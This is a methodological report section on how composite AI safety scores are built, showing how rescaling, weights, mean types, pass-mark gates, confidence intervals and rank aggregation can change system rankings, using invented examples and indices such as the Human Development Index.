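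Counting "partial" as 0.5 affects the scores in OWASP's own worked examples. If it counted as 0.25, an attack that spreads errors from one agent to others would fall from 9.4 to 9.1, below a deepfake extortion case, which would fall from 9.3 to 9.2. By OWASP's rule this reversal is harmless, since both cases stay in the critical band. But an example in which false data lead an agent to shut off a city's water supply would fall from 9.2 to 8.9, which would change its rating from critical to high.

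Some companies rate safety problems on a separate scale. Intigriti, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, still uses CVSS for AI security findings, such as a chatbot that reveals another customer's order, but agrees a table of severity levels with each client for harmful outputs. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, explains that hateful text may not compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that it does more harm in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Using a table avoids arithmetic on ratings, but "high" may not mean the same severity for every client.

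### Min-max scaling, z-scores and fixed anchors

Percentages avoid the problem of numbering labels, but their ranges can still differ widely. The invented systems A, B and C from the start of the report range from 75 to 88 on truthfulness and from 20 to 72 on safe conduct as an agent. Three common methods put such axes on one scale, where x is a system's result on one axis:

- **Min-max scaling:** (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest results among the systems compared.
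- **z-score:** (x − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and spread of those systems.
- **Fixed anchors:** (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor), using a floor and ceiling chosen in advance.

The three systems nearly tied on plain averages, but min-max scaling gives A a clear lead, with 0.75 against 0.55 for C and 0.375 for B. Suppose a weak system, D, joins the comparison. It scores 0 for refusing harmful requests, 70 for answering harmless ones, 0 for truthfulness and 70 for agent conduct.

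| System | Min-max without D | Min-max with D | z-score without D | z-score with D | Fixed anchors, 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.78 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.7425 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.7375 |
| D | – | 0.32 | – | −0.77 | 0.35 |

B overtakes A under both min-max scaling and z-scores, although neither system has changed. D's zeros stretch the range for refusals from 23 points to 98 and the range for truthfulness from 13 points to 88, so B's shortfalls on those axes count for less. The range for agent conduct is still 52 points, so B's lead there counts as much as before. The company that made B could therefore move it into first place by also entering D.

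Rescaling changes how much a point on one axis counts relative to a point on another. Under min-max scaling, a point of truthfulness counts four times as much as a point of agent conduct before D is added. Afterwards, a point of agent conduct counts 1.7 times as much as a point of truthfulness. The axes have equal weights in both cases, so a reader who checked only the published weights would miss the change.

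Fixed anchors solve this problem. If every axis has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100, the scores of A, B and C stay the same when other systems are added, and results from different years are comparable. The Human Development Index, for example, scores life expectancy between fixed limits of 20 and 85 years.

The choice of anchors is still a judgment, and it can decide the ranking. If the floor for refusing harmful requests is 50 instead of 0, the order is A (0.735), C (0.71), B (0.68). If the floor for agent conduct is 20 and the other floors stay at 0, the order reverses to B (0.725), C (0.71), A (0.69). Some anchors have a good justification. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for instance, 25% is a natural floor because guessing achieves it. A ceiling based on the best current model is harder to defend, because later models may all exceed it.

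Authors also have to decide how to treat results outside the anchors. Suppose the floor for agent conduct is 50, perhaps because anything lower is unacceptable. A's result of 20 then converts to −0.6. If the author keeps the negative value, A averages 0.54 and ranks below B, which has 0.67. If the author raises negative values to zero to keep the score bounded, A averages 0.69 and ranks above B, even though its agent conduct result is well below the floor.

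## Setting the weights

Rescaling an axis changes how much each of its points counts. Weights do the same thing openly. The builder multiplies each result by its axis's weight, usually a share of 1, and adds up the products. The order of the invented systems A, B and C depends on which axis gets the largest share:

| Weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on every axis | 74.0 | 74.25 | 73.75 | B, A, C |
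| 0.4 on refusing harmful requests, 0.2 on the others | 78.8 | 74.4 | 77.0 | A, C, B |
| 0.4 on answering harmless ones, 0.2 on the others | 77.2 | 74.4 | 71.0 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 on truthfulness, 0.2 on the others | 76.8 | 74.4 | 76.0 | A, C, B |
| 0.4 on agent conduct, 0.2 on the others | 63.2 | 73.8 | 71.0 | B, C, A |

B's lead under equal weights is fragile. If the builder lowers the weight of agent conduct from 25% to 24% and shares the difference among the other axes, A comes first.

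### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose refusing harmful requests has weight w1 and agent conduct has weight w2. A system that loses one point on refusals must then gain w1/w2 points on agent conduct to keep the same total. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, one point on refusals is worth two points on agent conduct. In the last row of the table, the rate is reversed, so two points on refusals are worth one on agent conduct.

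Ravallion wants the builders of country rankings to publish these rates, because many look indefensible once written out. The Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income. Ravallion calculated that the 2010 version valued an extra year of life expectancy at almost $9,000 of yearly income per person in the richest countries and $0.50 in Zimbabwe. A policy that lengthened lives in Zimbabwe by a year but reduced yearly income by 51 cents per person would therefore have lowered the country's score.

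The Multidimensional Poverty Index has an even stranger trade-off rate. Its weights make preventing a child's death equivalent to replacing a household's dirt floor and wood-burning stove and giving it a radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, Ravallion complained that the index adds up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price.

Three members of the Human Development Index team replied that their index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-off rates do not express anyone's values. Ravallion answered that the rates are part of the index whether or not anyone intended them. This is convincing, because the rates determine whether a country's score rises or falls when one component improves and another gets worse.

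The weights in a safety score also set how much of one component makes up for another. In GovScore, the rate is two for one between unauthorised actions and the completeness of the audit log. Under RiskRubric's original weights, five points of reputation made up for one point of security.

Ravallion notes that index builders usually state weights for the rescaled components and seldom check what trade-offs these imply between the original quantities. The builder of a safety score could state those trade-offs in plain units, such as how many more harmful requests in every hundred a system could answer and keep the same score if it failed one fewer agent task.

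### Where weights come from

In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, Decancq and Lugo survey six ways of setting weights and judge them by three principles. Whoever sets the weights should make them explicit enough for the public to scrutinise, choose them with the resulting trade-offs in mind, and respect people's preferences.

Equal weights are explicit, but the people who set them seldom discuss the trade-offs. The weights also tend not to change. Ravallion had hoped that public debate would improve the Human Development Index's equal weights, but they were still the same after 20 years.

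Experts can set weights by dividing 100 tokens among the axes, with more tokens for the more important ones. But an expert who puts 40 tokens on refusals and 20 on agent conduct may only mean that refusals matter more, while the formula will count one point on refusals as equal to two on agent conduct. It would be better to ask experts how many points on one axis would make up for losing a point on another. Some company rankings let a panel weigh the evidence at its own discretion, which leaves no weights for anyone to check.

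Principal component analysis sets the weights from the data by finding the weighted combination of axes that varies most among the systems compared. Axes that rise and fall together therefore get large weights. Ravallion considers this sensible only if all the axes are signs of one underlying attribute. If they measure different things, an important axis can get a small weight because it is unrelated to the others. In the invented example, A is the best system on three axes and the worst on agent conduct, so principal component analysis would give agent conduct the opposite sign from the other axes. Behaving more safely as an agent would then lower a system's score.

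Regression gives the weights that best predict a recorded outcome. Ravallion suggests it for the World Bank's Doing Business index, which rests on the idea that excessive regulation holds back investment and growth. A regression could show which regulations do so. For a safety score, the outcome might be the number of harmful incidents each system caused, but someone has to record those incidents first. Ravallion adds that anyone with a suitable outcome can use the regression directly and discard the composite.

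### Stated weight and real influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that a weight can be a poor guide to how much an axis affects the results. In its example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two, they account for 78% of the variation in the overall score, while teaching and administration account for 1.6% each.

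The dean can fix this by standardising the three measures so that they have the same spread. But if people who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, the measures still won't count equally. Teaching and administration are each associated with 66% of the variation in the total, and publications with 23%. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) A researcher could fairly complain that publications count least in a score that is supposed to weight all three equally.

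To measure an axis's influence, Paruolo and colleagues ask how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if that axis were the same for everyone. In symbols, the influence of axis x on total y is:

Influence = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Here E[y | x] is the average total among systems with a given result on x, and Var is the variance.

Paruolo and colleagues applied this measure to six published indices. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components the same weight, 2/7, but holding the first constant would have reduced the index's variance by 67%, and holding the second constant by only 9%. Negative correlations among the components caused this difference. Paruolo and colleagues call weights like those in the 2009 Human Development Index "little more than cosmetic". Those weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four indicators had nearly the same influence because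 they were strongly correlated.

They also tried to calculate the weights that would give each component its stated importance. For four of the five indices, this was impossible without some negative weights. It was possible for the Sustainable Society Index, but one of the two supposedly equal components needed a weight of 41% and the other 16%.

The same thing happens in safety scores. Among A, B and C, results span 52 points for agent conduct and 13 for truthfulness. With equal weights, differences in agent conduct can change the total by up to 13 points, and differences in truthfulness by only 3.25. The most extreme case is CORTEX's chatbot demonstration, where severity had a weight of 35% but accounted for all the variation in the score because nothing else varied.

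A large weight can also have almost no effect when a test is saturated, meaning that nearly all current models pass it. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests, a 40% weight on refusals can separate two models' totals by at most 0.8 points. This may be acceptable, since an axis on which all models do equally well shouldn't decide which is safest. But a reader who sees "refusals: 40%" will probably assume that refusals largely determine the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues advise builders to publish each component's influence and to stop presenting weights as measures of importance.

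### The case for simple weights

Predictive accuracy is a much better defence of simple weights than convenience. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes argued that even crude weights usually predict outcomes better than experts do. He called a weighted sum "proper" if a statistical method had chosen its weights to predict an outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights were equal or came from another source, such as intuition or a random number generator.

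Dawes compared these methods on five sets of data. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality scores to predict whether doctors would diagnose 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic. In the second and third, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The fourth compared an admissions committee's judgments of students with the ratings university staff later gave them. In the fifth, people estimated the values of ellipses, which experimenters had calculated from each ellipse's size, shape and shade.

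The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 sets of weights, which were random except for the direction of each measure.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new data | Regression, on the data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
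| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and random weights did at least as well as the judges. Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four comparisons on new data. Regression fits its weights partly to accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimates that it needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per measure to do better than equal weights. It did better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per measure, but worse on the data on grades, which had nine students per measure. By this rule of thumb, a regression for RiskRubric's six axes would need 90 to 120 AI systems with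 known outcomes, and one for GovScore's 18 metrics would need 270 to 360 robots.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

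The exact weights also matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated measures with the same spread, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

Equal weights once helped settle a public dispute in Denver, where the police wanted new ammunition and civil liberties groups objected. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and the city council accepted it.

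Dawes's results make a strong case for letting a safety panel choose the axes and then adding the scores with equal weights. This method would be easy to explain, and the results suggest that arguing over whether an axis deserves 20% or 25% is often a waste of time. But the results depend on conditions that safety scores may not meet.

The builder must know which direction is better on each axis. This is usually easy. For example, refusing a larger share of harmful requests is an improvement if nothing else changes. But builders sometimes get the direction wrong, as happened with inputs in CORTEX and GovScore.

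The axes must also be standardised. Dawes calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical" for measures on different scales. Most safety scores average raw percentages instead, but standardising would not necessarily give a more sensible result. With equal weights and z-scores, system A ranks first of the three invented systems despite its poor agent conduct.

Safety axes are most likely to fail the condition that they not be negatively correlated. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y drops from 0.80 to 0.50. At −0.8 it is zero, so a system's rank on one composite doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too, which makes two of the most common axes negatively correlated. In the invented example, agent conduct also gets worse as refusals improve. Weights matter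 most when axes conflict like this, and Dawes's findings give little reason to trust arbitrary weights in that case.

The last condition is an outcome to check the scores against. Dawes thought simple weights were reasonable even without one, for example when selecting graduate students for a vague long-term quality such as "professional self-actualization". But the reason to trust the method there is that it had worked in cases researchers could check. Safety scores have no comparable record of successful predictions.

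Dawes defended a way to choose the best options from a group, such as the strongest applicants. When a critic objected that the correlations ignored that some mistakes are worse than others, Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. Certifying an AI system requires an absolute standard, because the best of three systems may still be too dangerous to use.

### Testing how much the choices matter

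A builder who cannot justify one set of weights can still test whether the choice affects the conclusion. The builder lists the reasonable options for the weights, scales and axes, recalculates the score for many combinations, and reports the range of ranks for each system. This uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation.

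These choices should be varied together. *Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on choosing with several criteria, warns that different normalisations can lead to "markedly different rankings". The next table shows how the results for A, B and C depend on all three choices. The min-max scores are multiplied by 100.

| Axes | Weights | Scale | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Equal | Percentages | 74.0 | 74.25 | 73.75 | B, A, C |
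| All four | Equal | Min-max | 75.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 | A, C, B |
| All four | 0.4 on agent conduct | Percentages | 63.2 | 73.8 | 71.0 | B, C, A |
| All four | 0.4 on agent conduct | Min-max | 60.0 | 50.0 | 59.2 | A, C, B |
| Without answering harmless requests | Equal | Percentages | 68.7 | 74.0 | 78.3 | C, B, A |
| Without agent conduct | Equal | Percentages | 92.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | A, C, B |

Any system can finish first, and either A or B can finish last. If a builder put extra weight on agent conduct to penalise systems like A, A would still finish first under min-max scaling.

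The builder can also draw weights at random. If all sets of four weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, and the results stay as percentages, A comes first about 50% of the time, B 33% and C 17%. These figures are more informative than the half-point differences between the plain averages, but they include extreme cases where one axis gets nearly all the weight.

*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) avoids such extremes by assuming that people can at least agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each axis. Suppose they agree on 0.2 and 0.4 for each of the four axes. The four uneven sets of weights in the first table are then the most extreme ones allowed. Because the score is a weighted sum, any comparison that comes out the same way under all four sets also holds for every set in between. None of the comparisons among A,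 B and C passes this test. But B beats D, the weak system from the earlier scaling example, under any weights, because B is better on every axis.

Tests of published rankings have found similar instability. Ravallion cites an analysis of the Environmental Performance Index in which the ranks of 60 of 163 countries depended strongly on the builders' choices. Another analysis found that Georgia, ranked 18th in the Doing Business index, could plausibly belong anywhere from 11th to 59th. It also suggested publishing broad groups of countries instead of exact ranks.

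Many builders use a weaker test, calling an index robust if its original scores correlate highly with a reweighted version. This can mislead, as Ravallion shows with an index the World Bank used to distribute aid. The index gave extra weight to governance, and its correlation with an equally weighted version was 0.96, but the aid formula magnified small differences in the score. Ravallion estimated that, compared with equal weights, the extra weight on governance raised aid by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 eligible countries and cut it by at least 20% for 15 others. A pass mark for AI systems could have a similar effect, since a fraction of a point may decide whether a company can sell its product.

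Qin and colleagues recommend ranking robots under at least three sets of weights and reporting any reversals. GovScore passed this test, but three sets cover very few of the possible combinations of its 22 weights.

### Error bars and pass marks

Scores also vary because evaluators test a system on a limited sample. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) calculates how much this affects scores from SAFE AI, a method of scoring predictive models such as those that assess loan applications. SAFE AI gives equal weight to accuracy, robustness to altered inputs, and explainability, which it measures by removing input features and seeing how much the predictions change.

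They tested two credit models on 300 loan applicants. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 2,000 samples from these applicants with replacement and recalculated all three measures on each sample. One model scored 0.631, with a 95% interval from 0.603 to 0.661.

Using the same sample for all three measures is important because their errors are related. An unusual group of applicants might make a model look both more accurate and more robust than it is. In simulations, intervals that ignored these relationships contained the true score 80% to nearly 100% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The intervals of Sokolov and colleagues contained it 94% to 97% of the time.

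The interval allows three verdicts instead of just pass or fail. A system passes if its whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. In a simulation of an AI agent with one check before each action and another after it, the combined score was 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The system would pass at a threshold of 0.75 but be undecided at 0.80, even though its score is above both. At a threshold of 0.77, treating the two checks as independent would wrongly turn an undecided result into a pass.

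Reporting an interval with the score is a clear improvement on reporting the score alone, and other safety scores could be reported the same way. But the intervals are calculated with the weights and the rest of the design held fixed, and these can affect the score more than the sample does. For the credit model that scored 0.631, two other ways of averaging the same measures gave 0.535 and 0.699, both well outside the original interval. In the agent simulation, changing how the evaluators altered the inputs in the robustness test raised every score by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval.

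## Combining the axes: when strength in one place may hide weakness in another

The plain averages of A and B differ by only a quarter of a point, although A behaves safely in just 20% of agent tasks. A builder can make that weakness count for more by changing the weights or the formula. The table applies five common rules to the three invented systems. The gate in the last row rejects any system that scores below 50 on agent conduct, then ranks the rest by their arithmetic mean.

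| Rule | Formula for n equally weighted axes | A | B | C | Lowest result on one axis that still allows a score of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 74.0 | 74.25 | 73.75 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 62.8 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 48.4 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 42 |
| Minimum | Smallest of x₁ … xₙ | 20 | 72 | 60 | 74 |
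| Gate, then ranking | Arithmetic mean of the systems that pass | Rejected | 74.25 | 73.75 | 50 on agent conduct, 0 elsewhere |

The last column shows how far each rule lets high scores offset low ones, with four axes scored from 0 to 100. A system that scores 100, 100, 96 and 0 has an arithmetic mean of 74 despite failing completely on one axis. To reach a geometric mean of 74, a system needs at least 30 on every axis.

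The first four rules belong to one family. The builder raises each result to a power p, averages the answers and takes the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean and a p of −1 the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015), from the United Nations agency behind the Human Development Index, compares three sets of results with an arithmetic mean of 0.5: (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Their geometric means are 0.36, 0.44 and 0.5. Lowering p reduces the score more when the results are more uneven.

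A lower p also makes the relative value of a point on each axis depend on the system's current scores. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, a point on one axis is always worth a point on another. Under the geometric mean, one more point of agent conduct is worth about 4.9 points of refusals to system A, the ratio of its two scores (98/20). Under the harmonic mean, it is worth about 24 points, the square of that ratio.

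These rules suit axes where a high score on one is of little use without a high score on the other. HiveTrace ranks guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful content. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content a filter catches and the share of safe content it lets through. A filter that blocks everything scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, which gives an arithmetic mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of zero.

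Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean handle scores near zero badly. EuroSafeAI's earlier index, an equally weighted average of four dimensions, gives GLM-5 a score of 63 and the label "Fair", although the model scored 0 on one dimension. A geometric mean would give it 0 overall. GPT-5-Codex, which scored 1.94 on the same dimension and 64 in the index, would get 33. The arithmetic mean understates GLM-5's complete failure on that dimension, but a gap of two points on one dimension hardly justifies the geometric mean's gap of 33 overall.

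Emphasising the weakest result also emphasises its measurement error. Suppose a system's true result is 75 on each of four axes, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the four measured results will average about 72. With ten such axes it will average about 70, so the system would look less safe only because someone tested it on more axes. HiveTrace warns that small differences in its ranking may mean nothing, since it publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

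### Averaging relative results

Computer scientists had a different reason for using the geometric mean. They often report how long a computer takes to run a test program as a multiple of a reference machine's time. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that arithmetic means of such normalised results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended geometric means instead. An invented example shows why:

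| | Computer X | Computer Y | Y's time relative to X's | X's time relative to Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Program 2 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 25 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios makes each computer appear 25% slower than the other, depending on which one is the reference. The geometric mean gives a tie whichever is the reference. The same contradiction can arise in a safety score that takes the arithmetic mean of failure rates, each divided by the rate for last year's model.

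But a consistent answer can still be wrong. Computer Y finishes both programs in 40 seconds in total and X needs 50, so Y is the better choice for anyone who runs each program equally often. Smith (1988) warned that single-number summaries can cause "gross distortions of actual performance". If the figures were harmful failures instead of seconds, the two systems would have the same geometric mean and so appear equally safe, although one failed 25% more often.

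### Exchange rates in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index was an arithmetic mean of health, education and income until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric mean. UNDP reasons that development means the freedom to live a long, healthy and creative life, so success in one dimension should not fully make up for failure in another. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research at the time, gave the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. The country has more reason to improve health than it had before, but under an arithmetic mean an extra point of health still adds the same amount to the index.

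This switch largely produced the exchange rates that Ravallion criticised, in which a year of life was worth about $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the index's scale that its income result was nearly zero. Improving a result near zero raises a geometric mean sharply, so a very small gain in income could outweigh a year of life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that the new formula lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. It made a year of life worth over 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, although their incomes differed by a factor of 460.

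This undermines Rodríguez's example. Under the formula, gains count most in whichever dimension is furthest behind, and in the poorest countries that was often income. Ravallion points out that a poor country with a collapsing healthcare system could raise its index with even a little economic growth.

Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to pursue a life they value. In his view, the huge ratio shows how little extra income adds to capabilities in rich countries and does not measure what a life is worth in poor ones. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because UNDP had changed the formula precisely to change the trade-offs. He agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation. He preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also limits compensation but in his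 view has less objectionable exchange rates.

Ravallion has the stronger argument about the exchange rates, and other economists took it up. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) calls his criticism "compelling". The journal version of his work, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. According to UNDP, though, the switch had only a moderate effect on countries' ranks.

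UNDP also had to change the floor of its income scale. In 2010 the floor was $163 per person, Zimbabwe's income in 2008. UNDP lowered it to $100 the next year after realising that the geometric mean "degenerates in the proximity of zero". With the ceiling unchanged, the new floor would raise the income result of a country with $180 per person from 0.015 to 0.084 and its whole index by 77%, without making anyone there better off.

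A geometric mean would allow similar trade-offs in a safety score. A system that improved from 1% to 2% on agent conduct could fall from 98% to 49% on refusing harmful requests and keep the same composite score.

### What an average cannot certify

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Subodh Lonkar gives a short proof that better weights cannot stop a weighted average from masking a poor result on a critical axis.

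Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the critical axis has weight w, where w is less than 1. The first system gets full marks on every other axis and zero on the critical one, so its total is 1 − w. The second system scores b on every axis, so its total is b. If b is above zero but below 1 − w, the first system scores higher overall despite scoring lower on the critical axis. This can happen even when the critical axis has 90% of the weight. The first system then scores 10 out of 100, and a second system with 9 on every axis scores 9.

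Lonkar's proof covers arithmetic averages, but the geometric mean allows masking too. A system that scores 50 on a critical axis and 100 on three others has a geometric mean of 84, so it ranks above a system that scores 80 on all four. Even the minimum can rank systems in the wrong order on a particular axis. B has the highest minimum of the three invented systems but refuses the fewest harmful requests. B's minimum of 72 does at least guarantee that none of its results is below 72.

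The proof establishes that masking is possible and leaves open how often it happens among real systems. Lonkar would use composites only to rank systems that already meet the requirements, and proposes a gate to decide whether they do. A system passes only if

S ≥ τ and U ≤ η for every critical requirement,

where S is the composite score and τ is its lowest acceptable value. U is the upper confidence limit of the system's error rate on one requirement, and η is the highest error rate that the user can tolerate there.

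Using the upper limit instead of the measured rate makes the gate much harder to pass. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 100 flawless tests, that limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 tests without an error. Near-duplicate tests provide less evidence than independent ones. A user who wants 95% confidence in several gates at once also needs a stricter limit for each.

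Gates can also change which system wins. With floors of 80 for refusing harmful requests and 50 for agent conduct, only C passes, although it ranks below B on every average in the first table. If the builder adds a floor of 70 for answering harmless requests, C fails as well and no system passes, a result that a ranking cannot show because it always puts some system first.

The value judgments then lie in the choice of floors instead of weights. C passes if the floor for agent conduct is 60 but fails if it is 61. Lonkar wants users to set the floors before testing and not relax them afterwards, which at least stops a company from choosing floors it already knows its product clears. His paper is theoretical and does not test the gates on real systems.

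### Worst cases and capability in an EU dashboard

Emmerson and colleagues let readers of their dashboard choose how much strong results can make up for weak ones. The dashboard sorts 19 benchmarks into the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its worst-case mode scores each test item by the model's worst response to any version of it, then averages across items, so a model can still make up for failing one item by passing another.

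Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all average between 72.3 and 72.4, but their worst-case scores are 35.8, 50.3 and 49.3. The drop reflects inconsistency across versions of the same item. Suppose each item has five versions. A model that responds safely to every version of 72% of the items, and to no version of the rest, has an average and a worst-case score of 72. A model with an independent 72% chance of responding safely to each version also averages 72, but its expected worst-case score is 19. Users who try the same request several times are much more likely to get a harmful answer from the second model.

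Worst-case scores are also more vulnerable to faulty test items. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items kept the original harm, but only four of the eight paraphrased manipulation items did. A model's lowest score may therefore come from an item that no longer tests the intended risk.

The dashboard also has a slider that lowers the scores of more capable models:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

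Here s is the safety score, c is the model's result on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, and w is the slider's setting. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of safety and incapability. Only the safety score counts when w is 0, and only incapability counts when w is 1.

A strong, careful model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak, careless one s = 50 and c = 10. The careful model leads 80 to 50 when w is 0 but trails 57 to 67 when w is 0.5. The order changes when w is about 0.37. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider for exploring how risk depends on capability, and they don't recommend a setting.

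If a composite score is meant to describe how much harm a model could do, it should include capability. A model with no knowledge of biology is less dangerous than one with expert knowledge when both comply equally often with requests for help with a biological weapon.

If the score is meant to describe how well a model behaves, subtracting capability distorts it. A developer could raise the score by making the model worse at algebra. General capability is also a crude measure of dangerous capability, and being more capable in general can help a model recognise a disguised attack. The formula also gives a model with c = 100 a score of zero at any setting above 0, however safely the model behaves.

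Mixing capability and behaviour in one score also makes a low score hard to act on, because misbehaviour calls for better training or safeguards, while high capability may call for restricted access and stricter tests. It is better to report them separately and require safer behaviour from more capable models. The European Commission's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that uses capability triggers alongside safety benchmarks.

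### Combining rankings instead of scores

A builder who distrusts the scales can rank the systems on each axis and combine the rankings instead of the scores. Nobody then has to compare a point of truthfulness with a point of agent conduct, but the method ignores the size of each gap. With one vote per axis, System A beats both B and C by three votes to one because it ranks first on three of the four axes, even though it trails B by 52 points on agent conduct.

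The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such voting rule can meet four conditions at once when it ranks three or more systems. The rule must turn any possible set of votes into one consistent ranking. If every axis puts X above Y, the overall ranking must do so too. No single axis may always decide the outcome. The order of X and Y must depend only on how each axis orders those two, not on any other system.

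Simple majority voting across measures can fail to produce a consistent ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found an example in HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests. They ranked three models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

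Many leaderboards avoid cycles by ranking models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. But then the order of two models can depend on a third. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show this with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. They then add a fourth, W:

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
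|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each. After W is added, Y has 19 wins and X has 16. (The paper prints 17 for X, which doesn't affect the order.) W loses to Y on every task but beats X on three, so adding it puts Y ahead of X even though neither model's results on any task have changed.

This also happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Companies can influence rankings more directly by training a model on a benchmark's data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses this as election manipulation.

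Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable particular benchmarks are, because Arrow's theorem does not show this. Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are no more alike than random ones. To measure instability in 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the models in the other 80% that would change the top models' order most if added. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

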